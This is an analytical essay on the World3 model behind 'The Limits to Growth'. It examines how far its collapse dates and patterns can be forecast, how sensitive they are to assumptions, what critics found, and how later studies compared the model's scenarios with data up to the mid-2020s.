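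Calling dated forecasts "impossible in principle" is therefore too strong. How far ahead anyone can predict an industry's next peak depends on the damping, the noise and how well the period is known, all of which a modeller has to measure. Since Forrester defined noise as whatever the modeller cannot explain, a better model may also explain some of what was counted as noise. Lyneis (1998), in *System Dynamics In Business Forecasting*, accepts the argument of Appendix K but also describes a model of aircraft orders that correctly forecast a peak and the downturn after it.

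### How long a resource lasts

The collapse in World3's standard run is hard to date for a different reason. World3 has no random inputs, and its resource stock runs down only once, so the collapse is not part of a repeating cycle. Its timing depends mainly on how large the stock is and how fast people use it.

Suppose a resource would last s years at the present rate of use, but use grows at a rate g. After t years, people use e^(gt) times as much per year as they do now. Total use up to year T, measured in years of present use, is (e^(gT) − 1)/g. The resource runs out when this equals s, which gives

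T = ln(1 + gs) / g

The World3 team applied this formula to individual metals. Known chromium reserves would have lasted 420 years if use had stayed constant, but use was growing by 2.6 percent a year, which cut their life to 95 years.

The team did not know the original stock of the model's single generalized resource. Turner reports that the standard run assumed enough to last 250 years at a constant rate of use, roughly the figure for iron, and that the team also tried ten times as much. If use grows by 4 percent a year, the smaller stock lasts 60 years and the larger one 115.

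| Yearly change in use | 250 years' supply lasts | 2,500 years' supply lasts |
|---|---|---|
| +5% | 52 years | 97 years |
| +4% | 60 years | 115 years |
| +2% | 90 years | 197 years |
| None | 250 years | 2,500 years |
| −1% | Forever | Forever |

If consumption of a resource grows 4 percent a year, a stock ten times as large lasts only 55 years longer. Consumption doubles about every 17 years, and people use more in each doubling period than in all the earlier ones combined. Doubling the stock therefore makes it last less than 17 years longer.

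The same logic applies wherever exponential growth approaches a fixed limit. If a herd of 100 goats follows the S-shaped growth equation with r at 20 percent a year, it reaches half the hillside's carrying capacity in 11 years if that capacity is 1,000 goats, and in 23 years if it is 10,000.

In both 4 percent cases, use climbs faster and faster until the stock runs out. A modeller in 1970 who was sure of the growth rate but unsure of the stock by a factor of ten could have described this pattern with confidence. They could have dated the end only to somewhere between 2030 and 2085.

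Random variation in growth would have had little effect on the date. If the growth rate varied randomly from year to year around 4 percent, with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the date of exhaustion for the 250-year stock would typically shift by only about two and a half years. Random shocks are the main obstacle to dating the factory's next peak, but here they matter far less than the uncertainty about how much ore is in the ground.

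Some other uncertain numbers in World3 have little effect on the date. The team had limited evidence on when extraction would start to take a large share of industrial capital. But Turner reports that, in their tests, even large errors in this share had little effect on when resource costs rose, provided resource use grew by about 4 percent a year. At that rate, the stock in the standard run falls from half to a quarter of its original size in about nine years, so the date changes little wherever in that range costs start to rise.

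This robustness also weakens the case for refusing to give dates. Under steady growth, a tenfold uncertainty about the stock becomes a twofold uncertainty about the time, so a modeller who is confident of 4 percent growth should be willing to forecast "between 60 and 115 years", which could prove wrong. Forrester's practical objection to forecasting is also weaker here, because a warning 60 years ahead leaves decades for a change of policy to take effect.

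### If use stops growing

The bottom row of the table shows how much the run-out date depends on growth. If use falls by 1 percent a year, all future use adds up to 1/0.01, or 100 years' worth at the present rate, so a 250-year stock never runs out and 150 years' worth stays in the ground. The formula has no solution in this case because 1 + gs is negative and has no logarithm. A stock of s years never runs out if use falls by at least 1/s a year, which is only 0.4 percent for the 250-year stock.

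While use keeps growing, an error about the size of the stock changes only the date of exhaustion, but an error about growth can also change the pattern, from exhaustion to a slow decline in which the stock never runs out. Someone who does not know whether growth will continue therefore cannot claim to know the pattern better than the date, even if they know the stock is finite.

Growth may also respond to the shortage itself. In the World3 team's more detailed simulation of chromium, the price stayed low at first and then rose steeply. Buyers used the metal more efficiently and switched to substitutes, so yearly use followed a bell-shaped curve. Mining ended after 125 years, rather than the 95 the formula gives, with about 5 percent of the chromium left because it cost too much to extract. Much of the dispute over World3 is about whether real economies respond to scarcity sooner and more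 strongly than in this simulation.

The date of the response matters because it determines which patterns are still possible. If use of the 250-year stock grows by 4 percent a year and then falls by 1 percent a year, the stock is never exhausted as long as the decline begins within about 20 years. After 30 years of growth, use would have to fall by more than 1.7 percent a year, and after 50 years by more than 8 percent.

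## When the pattern depends on disputed assumptions

Modellers who ask critics to judge a model's structure rather than its dates have to defend that structure. Within four years of *The Limits to Growth*, several critics had changed assumptions in the world models, rerun them and found that the collapse disappeared. Most had to wait for the equations, which the book left out. Hecox (1976) notes in *Limits to Growth Revisited* that the technical report came out more than two and a half years after the book, though a few groups of critics saw drafts earlier.

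### Numbers, timing and pattern

Changing an assumption can alter a model's numbers, its timing or its pattern. For example, suppose a herd of 100 goats follows the S-shaped growth equation, with r at 20 percent a year, on a hillside that can feed 1,000. The herd reaches 500 in 11 years and levels off at 1,000. If the hillside can feed 1,200, the herd levels off at 1,200. If r is 15 percent, the herd takes nearly 15 years to reach 500. The curve is S-shaped in all these cases. But if hungry goats also destroy the soil, the herd overshoots and collapses, which is a different pattern.

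Changing a parameter's value can sometimes change the pattern, even without adding a feedback loop. When the goat dealer took four years to deliver rather than two, the swings in the herd's size grew instead of dying away.

The claim that a structure produces overshoot includes no number or date, so errors in a model's numbers or dates do not refute it. A change of assumptions that removes the overshoot does undermine the claim, but only if the change is believable, since anyone can prevent the collapse by assuming that industry never grows. A critic therefore has to run the model once with the new assumption to show that the pattern changes, and give evidence that the assumption is at least as credible as the old one. The critic can do both long before the predicted collapse.

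### The team's own tests

The World3 team varied parameters by hand and checked how the output changed, as Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros (2019) recount in *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model*. The larger changes included doubling resources or farm yields and assuming "unlimited" nuclear power with extensive recycling. According to *Major Global Modeling Studies*, no single technological change averted the collapse, and no combination delayed it beyond 2100.

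One reason for this result is that World3 contains several limits. Suppose a herd grazes a hillside that is short of both grass and water. If the owner brings in only hay, the herd grows until it runs out of water, and if he brings in only water, it runs out of grass. Someone who tested each remedy alone would find that neither saves the herd, though both together might. In the same way, lifting one limit in World3 lets industry grow until it meets another.

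The team combined its remedies, but most of them were one-time changes. Pollution per unit of output fell to a quarter and stayed there while industry kept growing. At 4 percent annual growth, total pollution returns to its old level after 35 years. One-time changes also do little to make resources last longer. Doubling the stock and cutting use to a quarter extends a supply from 250 years to 2,000 at constant use, but if use grows 4 percent a year, the supply lasts only 110 years instead of 60.

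### Progress that continues

In *Models of Doom* (1973), a group at the University of Sussex let technology and available resources grow at a steady yearly rate instead of in these steps, and found that this postponed the collapse indefinitely.

The depletion formula shows how a steady rate can have such an effect. Suppose that resource use would grow at a rate g without any progress, that the amount needed per unit of output falls at a rate a, and that discoveries add a fraction d to the remaining stock each year. The time until a stock of s years runs out is then

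T = ln(1 + (g − a − d)s) / (g − a − d)

This is the earlier formula with g − a − d in place of g. With 4 percent growth and a 250-year supply, it gives these results:

| Yearly progress in efficiency and in discovery | The stock lasts |
|---|---|
| None | 60 years |
| 1% each | 90 years |
| 1.5% each | 125 years |
| 2% each | 250 years |
| 2.2% each | Forever |

Progress of 1 percent a year changes only the timing, while 2.2 percent changes the pattern. In this simple case, a difference of little more than one percentage point in each rate determines whether the world runs out.

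The World3 team replied that technology costs money, takes time and cannot keep improving forever in a finite world. They have a point about the very long run, since efficiency gains of 2 percent a year for 200 years would cut the resources needed per unit of output to about a fiftieth. But the team itself had assumed that resource use per unit would fall to a quarter at once in 1975. At 2 percent a year, that takes 70 years, and until then the Sussex assumption is the more cautious one. The two sides disagree about whether progress stops at that point.

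The Sussex group also thought that World3's single class of pollutant distracted from urgent local problems that people could still solve. Other critics wanted the model to include another balancing loop, because they expected local pollution to provoke a public reaction and then a technical remedy. Hecox agreed that the model left out this social adaptation, but replied that the critics had not justified ignoring the time societies take to recognize a problem.

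That delay matters because a balancing loop that acts late may not prevent overshoot. Evidence about the delay already existed in 1973, since Britain had passed its Clean Air Act in 1956, less than four years after a deadly London smog. But smog is visible and kills within days, whereas World3's pollutants build up slowly and do much of their harm later. The London case suggests that societies can react quickly, but not that they will do so for the kind of pollution in the model.

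### Prices, substitutes and births

The economist William Nordhaus attacked World2, Forrester's smaller predecessor to World3, in "World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data" (1973). He complained that Forrester had not taken the model's relationships from data and had left out prices, substitution and technical progress. He reported that fairly simple changes to the assumptions about population, technology or substitution made the model's projections much more optimistic.

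His complaint about data applies less to World3, whose team analysed many published figures and listed its sources in 1974. The missing mechanisms are a more serious problem for both models, because higher prices and substitution could soften the effects of scarcity.

Economists often describe substitution with a formula in which output is proportional to a power of resource use. If the exponent is 0.05 and everything else stays the same, halving resource use lowers output by only 3.4 percent, a loss that modest technical progress can outweigh. But the same formula implies that an economy could produce 71 percent of its normal output with a thousandth of the resources, which is hard to believe of an economy that depends on fuel and metal.

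At the opposite extreme, World3 allows no substitution between technology and resources, according to *Major Global Modeling Studies*. The team's separate simulation of chromium did include prices and substitutes, and mining still ended. That run shows that a price does not make a metal last forever, but buyers may have switched to something else by the time the metal is gone, so the run does not establish that the economy would suffer.

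Nordhaus also argued that the model's population equations contradicted the data, since population grows more slowly in richer countries. Forrester, Low and Mass (1974) answered in *The debate on World dynamics* that he had considered one influence on population and ignored others acting at the same time. Suppose better food raises births by 20 percent, and the other effects of a higher living standard lower them by 40 percent. With both effects, births are 1.2 × 0.6, or 72 percent of their former level. The model can therefore include a curve on which births rise with food and still produce fewer births in rich countries.

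The reply is logically sound, but it also limits how far the data can support the model. Many pairs of curves would give the same 72 percent, so a comparison of rich and poor countries cannot confirm the separate effects the modellers chose. It also does not settle the dispute about technical progress, which matters more for the pattern. Ugo Bardi, a chemist who defends *The Limits to Growth*, dismisses part of Nordhaus's paper as personal accusations and unsubstantiated statements. Even if he is right about those passages, the question about technical progress still needs an answer.

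The critics also had birth data that did not depend on any model. Hecox cites a 1972 article by Mahbub ul Haq, an economist at the World Bank, which reported falling fertility in 56 of the 66 countries with accurate data. Haq expected population growth to slow after 1980. Hecox points out that slower growth alone would not remove the danger, because population would become much larger before it stopped growing.

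### Three changes of 10 percent

Vermeulen and de Jongh (1976) made much smaller changes to World3. They varied its parameters one at a time to find the most sensitive, then changed several of these together. Heath and colleagues quote their finding that "changing three parameters by 10% each in 1975" averts the collapse of world population.

The three parameters were the capital needed per unit of output, the share of output that people consume, and the average lifetime of industrial capital. Vermeulen and de Jongh tried two combinations. The first slows industrial growth by raising the first two parameters and shortening the lifetime of capital, and the second does the reverse to speed growth up. The first is presumably the one that averted the collapse.

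A rough calculation shows why 10 percent is enough. Industrial capital grows by the difference between investment and wear:

growth = 0.95 × share of output invested / capital per unit of output − 1 / lifetime

The 0.95 accounts for the 5 percent of capital used in extraction. In World3, a unit of yearly output needs 3 units of capital, people consume 43 percent of output, and capital lasts 14 years. If farms and services take another 22 percent, 35 percent is left for investment. The last column of the table assumes resource use grows as fast as capital.

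| Change | Growth of capital | A 250-year supply lasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9% a year | 61 years |
| 10% more capital per unit of output | 2.9% | 72 years |
| 10% more consumption | 2.6% | 78 years |
| 10% shorter lifetime | 3.1% | 69 years |
| All three | 0.9% | 131 years |

Growth is sensitive because it is the small difference between investment, about 11 percent of capital a year, and wear, about 7 percent. Together, the three changes cut that difference by three-quarters. They extend the life of the stock by 70 years, compared with a total of 38 when each change is made separately, because slowing growth from 2 percent to 1 percent adds far more years than slowing it from 4 percent to 3 percent. A modeller who tested the parameters one at a time and added up the effects would miss almost half of the added years.

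The World3 team could say that this supports their explanation, because their stabilized world also avoids collapse by limiting industrial growth, so a run in which industry grows slowly should avoid it too. But they thought avoiding collapse would take deliberate and drastic policies. If ordinary errors in three parameters have the same effect, the standard run is a much less reliable guide to what happens without those policies.

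It is also unclear whether the collapse was averted or only postponed. The stock in the last row of the table still runs out, after 131 years. World3 runs stop in 2100, so a collapse that has moved to 2120 looks the same on the graph as one that never comes. Finding out whether the pattern has changed, and not just the timing, requires a longer run.

### A million random combinations

Heath and colleagues varied all of World3's parameters at random in a million runs. They based the size of each variation on the original data when there was enough of it. Otherwise, they used standard deviations of 5 to 20 percent, which they admitted were essentially arbitrary.

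Population projections for 2030 differed by 3.76 billion people across the middle 90 percent of the runs, and some runs peaked above 10 billion, compared with about 7 billion in the standard run. Yet more than 95 percent of the runs had nearly the same shape. A few escaped collapse without any change of policy. Nebel (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, likewise found that refitting a later version of World3 to newer data raised most peaks and moved them a few years later, but the model still produced overshoot and collapse.

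These results are compatible with those of Vermeulen and de Jongh, because a combination of changes that removes the collapse can exist and still be rare. Vermeulen and de Jongh chose changes that all push in the same direction, whereas in a random sample an error that speeds up growth usually offsets one that slows it. If the three parameters in the table varied independently with standard deviations of 10 percent, only about one run in twenty would have growth as low as 0.9 percent.

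How rare it really is depends on whether the errors are independent, as Heath and colleagues assumed. People may respond to scarcity in several ways at once, such as using less metal, recycling more and investing in substitutes. Random sampling would seldom produce that combination, even if rising prices cause it. The runs also kept each parameter fixed throughout, so they describe a society that never adapts.

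The million runs did not test the model's structure either, because changing a parameter by 10 percent cannot turn multiplication into addition or add a missing sector. Heath and colleagues point out that World3 has no separate sector for renewable resources, and that this makes a collapse nearly certain. The team also made a smaller structural choice, to multiply the influences on life expectancy rather than add them. Hayes notes in American Scientist that if health services fell to zero, adding would only remove their contribution, while multiplying would pull life expectancy down to the model's minimum.

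*Classical Economics on Limits to Growth* (Saeed, 2005) models the theory of David Ricardo, the nineteenth-century economist, in which population grows until wages fall to subsistence. Land is scarce but does not wear out, and the economy settles into a poor but stable equilibrium. When Saeed made a single structural change, allowing the resource to be depleted, the same economy overshot and declined. This result supports the World3 team's reasoning about the effects of depletion, but it also shows how much their conclusion depends on the assumption that industry runs on a stock that nothing can replenish or replace.

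### Evidence available at the time

The modellers sometimes defended their assumptions by pointing out that the model fit past data. According to Creative Computing's *Doomsday, Says MIT Computer, May Be Just 100 Years Away* (1976), critics said the pollution equations rested largely on opinion, and Meadows replied that the model matched the trends from 1900 to 1970.

That match provides very little evidence about the collapse. In the standard run, depletion has not yet made extraction more costly by 1970, so the mechanism that later ends growth has had no effect on the data. A model without it could fit them just as well. Heath and colleagues similarly note that a plain exponential curve would also fit population and industrial output.

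Evidence about the separate assumptions is more useful, and much of it comes out every year. Statisticians can measure how fast resource use per unit of output is falling, how much ore prospectors find and how many children people have. These figures cannot prove what will happen in 2050, because trends can change, but critics can use them to judge which of two assumptions has better support now, without waiting to see whether the predicted collapse happens.

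System dynamicists have often replied that their critics misunderstand what the models are for. Forrester said this about reviews of his own book and *The Limits to Growth* in an interview in Oltmans's *On Growth* (1974). Featherston and Doolan's *A Critical Review of the Criticisms of System Dynamics* makes much the same argument. But system dynamicists also disagree among themselves about the models' purpose. When some of them attacked Earth4All, a newer global model, Randers (2024) called the dispute a continuation of an old debate among "subschools" about the purpose and practice of modelling.

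This answer meets the complaint that World3 has the wrong population for 1993, but not the Sussex group's objection that a different assumption produces different behaviour. To answer that objection, a modeller has to argue that efficiency and discoveries will not keep growing by a little over 2 percent a year, or that such growth would not be enough.

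## World3 against the calendar

Many critics of *The Limits to Growth* took dates from the book and waited for them to pass, paying little attention to the structure of its model, World3. More sympathetic researchers have since also relied on dates to defend the book, comparing World3's curves with decades of data.

### Nineteen minerals

The dates that caused the most trouble came not from World3 but from Table 4, a list of 19 minerals and fuels in the chapter after *The Nature of Exponential Growth*. Column 2 gives the known reserves of each, as the US Bureau of Mines reported them in 1970. Column 3 is those reserves divided by one year's consumption, which is how long they would last at a constant rate of use. Column 4 has the Bureau's high, average and low projections of growth in use. For column 5, the team used the depletion formula to calculate the years until the known reserves run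 out if use grows at the average projected rate. For column 6, they repeated the calculation with five times the known reserves.

| Resource | Years at constant use (column 3) | Average growth in use (column 4) | Years with growth (column 5) | Years with growth and five times the reserves (column 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11 | 4.1% | 9 | 29 |
| Mercury | 13 | 2.6% | 13 | 41 |
| Silver | 16 | 2.7% | 13 | 42 |
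| Petroleum | 31 | 3.9% | 20 | 50 |
| Copper | 36 | 4.6% | 21 | 48 |
| Tungsten | 40 | 2.5% | 28 | 72 |
| Aluminium | 100 | 6.4% | 31 | 55 |
| Coal | 2,300 | 4.1% | 111 | 150 |

The last four columns show which countries hold, mine and use each resource, and the US share of world consumption, which was 33 percent for oil and 63 percent for natural gas. The team thought that disputes between producing and consuming countries might arise long before any physical shortage. The Arab oil embargo began the following year, so this passing remark proved more accurate than most of the numbers in the table.

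### "Exhausted within 40 years"

The economists Peter Passell, Marc Roberts and Leonard Ross reviewed the book for the *New York Times* in 1972. According to Turner, they attributed to it the statement that world reserves of silver, tungsten, mercury and other vital materials would be "exhausted within 40 years". That fits column 3, which gives tungsten 40 years and silver and mercury less. They also wrote that every simulation with the model ends in collapse, but the stabilized world run does not.

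The claim grew more extreme as others repeated it. *Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst, 2020), a Harvard master's thesis, lists *Forbes*, *The Economist* and the political scientist Bjørn Lomborg among those who revived it and then dismissed the book because the world had not run out of resources. Even the United Nations Environment Programme wrote in 2002 that the book had concluded the world would collapse by 2000. Turner also found a textbook on sustainable development which claimed that such models showed humanity and most other life dying out by about 2195, nearly a century after World3's runs end.

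Some people also treated the outcome of a famous bet as evidence against the book. In 1980 the ecologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that the price of five metals would rise within ten years, and he lost. But as Branderhorst points out, nobody on the World3 team took part, and the model doesn't represent individual metals.

Turner made three points in reply. The first is that every run in the book is still growing in 2000, so none has collapsed by then. This is correct, and it means the claim that the book predicted collapse by that year is false.

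He also objected that the figures came from the Bureau of Mines. This is only partly right, because the Bureau supplied the reserve figures and growth rates but the team calculated columns 5 and 6.

His last point was that critics such as Lomborg quoted column 5 and ignored column 6. This was a better defence in 2008 than it is now. Counting from 1970, ten of the 19 resources would have run out by 2000 on column 5's figures, but only gold would have on column 6's. By 2026, eight would have run out even on column 6's figures, including copper, oil and natural gas, but the world still produces all eight.

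Both columns fail as forecasts largely because reserves grow as companies explore and techniques improve. Reserves are only the part of the resource in the ground that companies have found and can extract at a profit. The 455 billion barrels of oil in the table would have run out in 2001 even if use had stayed at its 1970 level.

The team did not present the columns as forecasts. Just after the table, they wrote that actual availability would depend on factors much more complicated than either index could express, and then turned to their simulation of chromium. But they also described the figures in column 5 as the "probable lifetime" of each resource if growth continued. That wording made it easy for careless readers to remember "probable" and forget the condition.

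### The deadlines in the book

The critics had a better case than the misquotations suggest, because the book contains dates that the team stood behind. Its graphs have a time axis from 1900 to 2100. The team left out the vertical scales and made the horizontal one "somewhat vague" to draw attention to the shapes of the curves. They also wrote that the exact timing of events in the standard run was not meaningful. But in the same paragraph they concluded that, without major change in the system, growth in population and industry would "certainly stop within the next century, at the latest".

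*The Limits to Growth* justifies its confidence by explaining that the model uses the most optimistic estimate in every doubtful case and leaves out wars and epidemics, so it is "biased to allow growth to continue longer" than it probably could in reality. This makes the standard run's dates more informative than the disclaimer suggests. If the model errs towards late dates, growth should end no later than it does in the run, so growth past that point counts against the model more than an early end does.

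The book also warns of "a desperate land shortage before the year 2000" if population growth and the land needed per person stayed the same. The team put the world's potential farmland at 3.2 billion hectares. Each person needed 0.4 hectares for food and 0.08 for housing, roads and similar uses, so the land would support about 6.7 billion people. A population of 3.6 billion in 1970, growing by 2.1 percent a year, would reach that number in 1999.

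The world passed 6.7 billion in about 2007 without a desperate shortage of land. Neither condition had held, because population growth had slowed and farmers had roughly doubled the grain they got from each hectare. In the same passage, the team had calculated that each doubling of yields would delay the crisis by about 30 years. The warning was therefore correct as a conditional projection, but it gave little idea of what was likely to happen, because yields were already rising when the team wrote it.

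### Thirty years of data

Turner compared the three scenarios with data for 1970 to 2000. He left out the earlier decades because the team had used them to calibrate the model. He adjusted most of the data series to equal the model's output in 1970, so that each comparison began with no error, and then measured how far the two had drifted apart. His overall measure was the normalised root mean square deviation:

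error = √(average of (model − data)²) / average of the data

A value of 10 percent means the model typically misses by a tenth of the variable's average size. For the standard run, the error was below 20 percent for every variable except the death rate, and it was generally smaller than for the other two scenarios. In 2000, the comprehensive technology run had twice as much food per person as the real world, and the stabilized world run had a quarter fewer people.

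Turner also compared the values in 2000 and the speed at which they were changing. He treated differences of up to 20 percent in value and 50 percent in speed as within the uncertainty of the data and the model. This is how the standard run did:

| Variable | Value in 2000, compared with data | Rate of change, compared with data |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 0% | +25% |
| Birth rate | +15% | −15% |
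| Death rate | +40% | +70% |
| Food per person | −5% | −30% |
| Industrial output per person | +5% | +10% |
| Services per person | −5% to +30% | +25% to +470% |
| Pollution | +15% | +80% |
| Resources remaining | −25% to −5% | +80% to +415% |

The match for population looks perfect because the model's birth and death rates are both too high, and the two errors nearly cancel. In 2000 the world had about 22 births and 9 deaths per 1,000 people, a difference of 13. If both rates are too high by the percentages in the table, the model has about 25 births and 13 deaths, a difference of 12, so its population grows almost as fast. The comprehensive technology run matched population at least as well, so population could not show which scenario the world was following.

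The resource stock matters most, because its depletion causes the collapse in the standard run, and the model fits the data poorly here. The stock in the model was shrinking 1.8 to 5 times as fast as in the data. The range is wide because nobody knows how large the original stock was. Turner assumed that metals would not run short and used fossil fuels for the comparison. His low estimate of the original stock was 60,000 exajoules (a unit of energy), of which 76 percent was left in 2000. His high estimate was 150,000 exajoules, of which 91 percent was left.

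Using the low estimate, Turner expected extraction costs to rise noticeably by about 2030, as the stock nears half its original size. A rough calculation gives a similar date. If the world used 340 exajoules of fossil fuel in 2000 and use grows by 2 percent a year, half the low estimate is gone by about 2033 and half the high estimate by about 2076. So although World3 had fit the data well overall for thirty years, the date when rising extraction costs, the decisive mechanism, would take effect was still uncertain by more than 40 years.

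The pollution result depends on the baseline. Turner measured pollution by carbon dioxide and subtracted 300 parts per million because the model has no pollution in 1900. Carbon dioxide rose from about 326 to 370 parts per million between 1970 and 2000, so the excess over 300 grew by a factor of 2.7, and the standard run was 15 percent too high. Branderhorst later subtracted 297, a measured value for 1900. With that baseline the excess grew by a factor of only 2.5, which would put the standard run about 23 percent too high, outside Turner's limit.

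A limit of 20 percent is also easy to meet when a variable changes slowly. The world's food supply rose from about 2,400 to 2,700 kilocalories per person per day over the 30 years, so a forecast of no change would have had an error of about 7 percent. The same forecast would have failed for population, with an error of nearly 30 percent. The test can therefore rule out some poor forecasts, but some of the standard run's passes are only weak evidence that the model is accurate.

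All three scenarios also come from the same model, so the comparison can show which set of assumptions the world came closest to, but not whether World3 is better than a different model. Nobody adopted the policies in the stabilized world run, for example, so it would have fitted badly even if World3 were a perfect model. Turner acknowledged that his comparison tested the scenarios as much as the model.

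### Four scenarios that had barely separated

Branderhorst's thesis extended the comparison to data available in 2019. She used World3-03, the version in the 2004 edition of the book, which the team had recalibrated around 1990. She also added a fourth scenario, the standard run with twice the resources. For each of ten variables, she counted which scenarios came closest to the data, including ties.

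She expected the standard run to fit best, as it had for Turner, but it came third.

| | Standard run | Doubled resources | Comprehensive technology | Stabilized world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variables on which it fitted best | 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Population, compared with data | −6% | −5% | −5% | −11% |
| Birth rate | −18% | −12% | −12% | −24% |
| Food per person | −13% | −12% | −11% | −8% |
| Human welfare | −3% | −1% | 0% | 0% |
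| What happens next | Collapse from depletion | Collapse from pollution | Moderate decline | No collapse |

The ranking depends on small differences. Branderhorst thought global data were unlikely to be accurate to within 10 percent, and the four scenarios differ by less than that on most variables. For pollution and resources, they had hardly diverged. She warned that a few more years of data could reverse the order.

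Of the two scenarios that fitted best, one ends in collapse and the other in a moderate decline. They match the recorded population, birth rate and food supply almost equally well, so these data give no reason to expect one ending over the other.

Branderhorst later published the work under the name Herrington, and her three accounts of it give different dates by which a reader could check the result. The thesis has food production, industrial capital and welfare declining within three decades, or by about 2050. Her summary for the Club of Rome has economic growth stopping within two decades, or by about 2040. *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington 2021), the journal article, has welfare, food and industrial production ceasing to grow "over the next decade or so", or by about 2031. The dates may differ partly because the thesis describes a decline, while the other two describe a halt in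 growth.

She also repeated the test with the 1972 version of the model. In Turner's last comparison, from 2014, the standard run had fitted best on six variables and the comprehensive technology run on three. In her test, five years later, the standard run fitted best on three and the comprehensive technology run on four. The standard run now had 27 to 45 percent less of its resources left than the estimates for the real world. It had already used up resources too fast in Turner's first comparison, and the gap had since grown.

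### A recalibrated model

In 2023, Nebel and three colleagues changed the parameters of World3-03 to bring its output closer to the last 50 years of data. Their program took 35 parameters one at a time, tried values from half to one and a half times the original, kept whichever gave the smallest total error, and started again from the new set. This lowered the total error by 18 percent compared with the standard run.

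Some of the new values are hard to believe. The share of working-age people in the labour force rose from 75 to 102 percent. The time needed to develop land for cities and industry fell from ten years to about six months. The delay before pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to more than 110. The largest relative change the paper reports is in the lifetime of industrial capital, from 2 years to 15, but World3's original value was 14 years, so the real change is probably much smaller.

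Impossible values suggest that the program was fitting curves, not measuring the world. A better overall fit can also hide worse fits for individual variables. Here, the errors for food, resources and human welfare all increased.

For food, the program compared yearly growth rates, and the error was 1.11 times the average growth rate. A forecast of no growth in any year would have an error of at least 1 on this measure, and only slightly more if growth was steady. The recalibrated model therefore did little or no better on food than that forecast.

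The most important result is that fifty years of data were not enough to determine the size of the resource stock, on which the date of the collapse chiefly depends. The published run began with the doubled stock and ended with one 30 percent larger than in the standard run. When Nebel and colleagues started from the standard stock instead, the program settled on a value slightly below it. The two fits were nearly equally good.

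### When industry peaks

People who wanted a date from World3 have read several different ones off its graphs. Warm (2026), in *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, collected the years in which industrial output peaks in successive versions:

| Version | Standard resources | Doubled resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 book | About 2010 | About 2025 |
| 1974 technical report | About 2018 | About 2035 |
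| 2004 version, as Herrington used it | About 2020 | About 2035 |

Doubling the stock delays the peak by 15 to 17 years, which is what the depletion formula gives for growth of about 4 percent a year. The dates for the standard run are less settled, because the graph has no vertical scales and a vague time axis, and readers of the same curve can disagree by a decade or more. An article on the website Resilience dates the decline in industrial output from the mid-2020s and the decline in population from the mid-2030s.

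Nebel and colleagues did not list peak years for the recalibrated run. They wrote that industrial output had reached its peak "today", meaning 2023, earlier than in the standard run of the 2004 version. Food and population peaked a few years later than in that run, where population peaks in about 2030. They put the collapse between 2024 and 2030. The summary that the recalibration moved most peaks "a few years into the future" is therefore true of food and population but not of industry, which peaks first.

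They also warned that readers could not rely on the timing of the peaks, because the resource and pollution data were the least accurate. Others used the dates anyway. Klement (2025), in *The limits to growth are coming closer*, an investment newsletter, took the charts to mean that industrial output and food production were both peaking "right about now".

### The peaks and the record so far

| | Recalibrated run | What has happened |
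|---|---|---|
| Industrial output | Peak in about 2023, then a steep fall | Still growing in 2024 and 2025 |
| Food | Peak in about 2025, as Klement reads the chart | Record grain harvest in 2025 |
| Population | Peak in the early or middle 2030s | About 8.2 billion in 2025, growing by some 70 million a year |

Of the three forecasts, only the one for industry has a clear result, and it was wrong. Warm ran the recalibrated model and got the same graphs, which show industrial output collapsing in 2025 or earlier. In January 2026 he wrote that no such slump had occurred. He blamed the pandemic, which had depressed the economic data for 2020 to 2022 and so caused the program to set the resource stock too low.

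Warm then fitted the model again, changing only the stock and using world motor vehicle production to represent all industry. The best fit came with a stock of 1.55 trillion tonnes instead of 1.3 trillion. The extra amount would last about four years under the depletion formula with 4 percent growth. World industry is at its peak now, according to his figures.

Vehicle production is a poor stand-in for industrial output. It peaked in 2017 and was only returning to that level in 2025, while total industrial output grew. A fit to total output would probably have given a larger stock and a later peak. Warm could not tell which of three stock sizes was right, but found that vehicle production in 2026 to 2028 might show which.

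The test for food is weaker. Warm found no decline in cereals or meat in data up to 2023, and perhaps a slight one in fish after 2018. A record harvest in 2025 is evidence against a peak that year or earlier, but only weak evidence, because harvests vary with the weather. World3's population peak is not due yet. The UN expects population to peak in the 2080s at about 10.3 billion, around half a century later than in World3, so data from the 2030s should distinguish between the two forecasts.

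A real downturn with a different cause can also look like the predicted one. In 2023 Nebel and colleagues pointed to three signs that a turn had begun. The UN's Human Development Index had fallen since 2019, its education component had started to fall in 2021, and the world's death rate had risen in 2020 for the first time since 1964. Covid is a far simpler explanation, and by 2023 the index and the death rate had both recovered. It takes several more years of data to tell whether a change in a noisy series is a turning point.

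### Growth is a weak test of collapse

The fit from 1970 to 2000 has the same limitation as the earlier match with data up to 1970, because the parts of World3 that cause the collapse had still hardly begun to act. Extraction costs had not started to climb. Pollution at its 2000 level shortens lives in the model by only 0.2 percent, and it has to reach 40 times its 1970 level to shorten them by 10 percent. The curves up to 2000 would have looked almost the same without these two effects.

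Turner argued that the fit was still informative. World3's sectors affect one another, so a serious flaw in one should spread to the others and distort several curves at once. This argument is fair for links that were active, such as those between industry, food and births, but it does not apply to a link that has had no effect yet. Turner accepted that full confirmation would require either the collapse itself or good evidence beforehand about the thresholds at which depletion and pollution do harm.

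It is also unclear whether the model predicts population better than a straight line does. By the book's figures, the world had 3.6 billion people in 1970 and was growing by 2.1 percent, or 76 million people, a year. A straight line at that pace gives 7.4 billion in 2020, about 5 percent below the actual 7.8 billion, while the 1972 standard run was 7 percent too low.

This comparison is too generous to straight-line extrapolation, because it is easy to pick the right line afterwards. In 1970 most people would have assumed that population would keep growing by the same percentage each year, not by the same number of people. Growth of 2.1 percent a year gives 10.2 billion in 2020, which is 31 percent too high. World3 did much better than that. It also did better on industrial output per person, which had been growing by 5 percent a year in the 1960s. Thirty more years at that rate would have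 more than quadrupled output per person by 2000, far above what happened, whereas the standard run was close. World3 includes reasons for growth to slow down, which an exponential curve lacks. The data support World3 on the slowdown but not on the collapse, because many models without a collapse also have growth slowing.

Nebel and colleagues likewise regarded their recalibrated model as valid only for the rising part of the curves, because people would probably reorganise the economy in a collapse but World3's relationships stay fixed.

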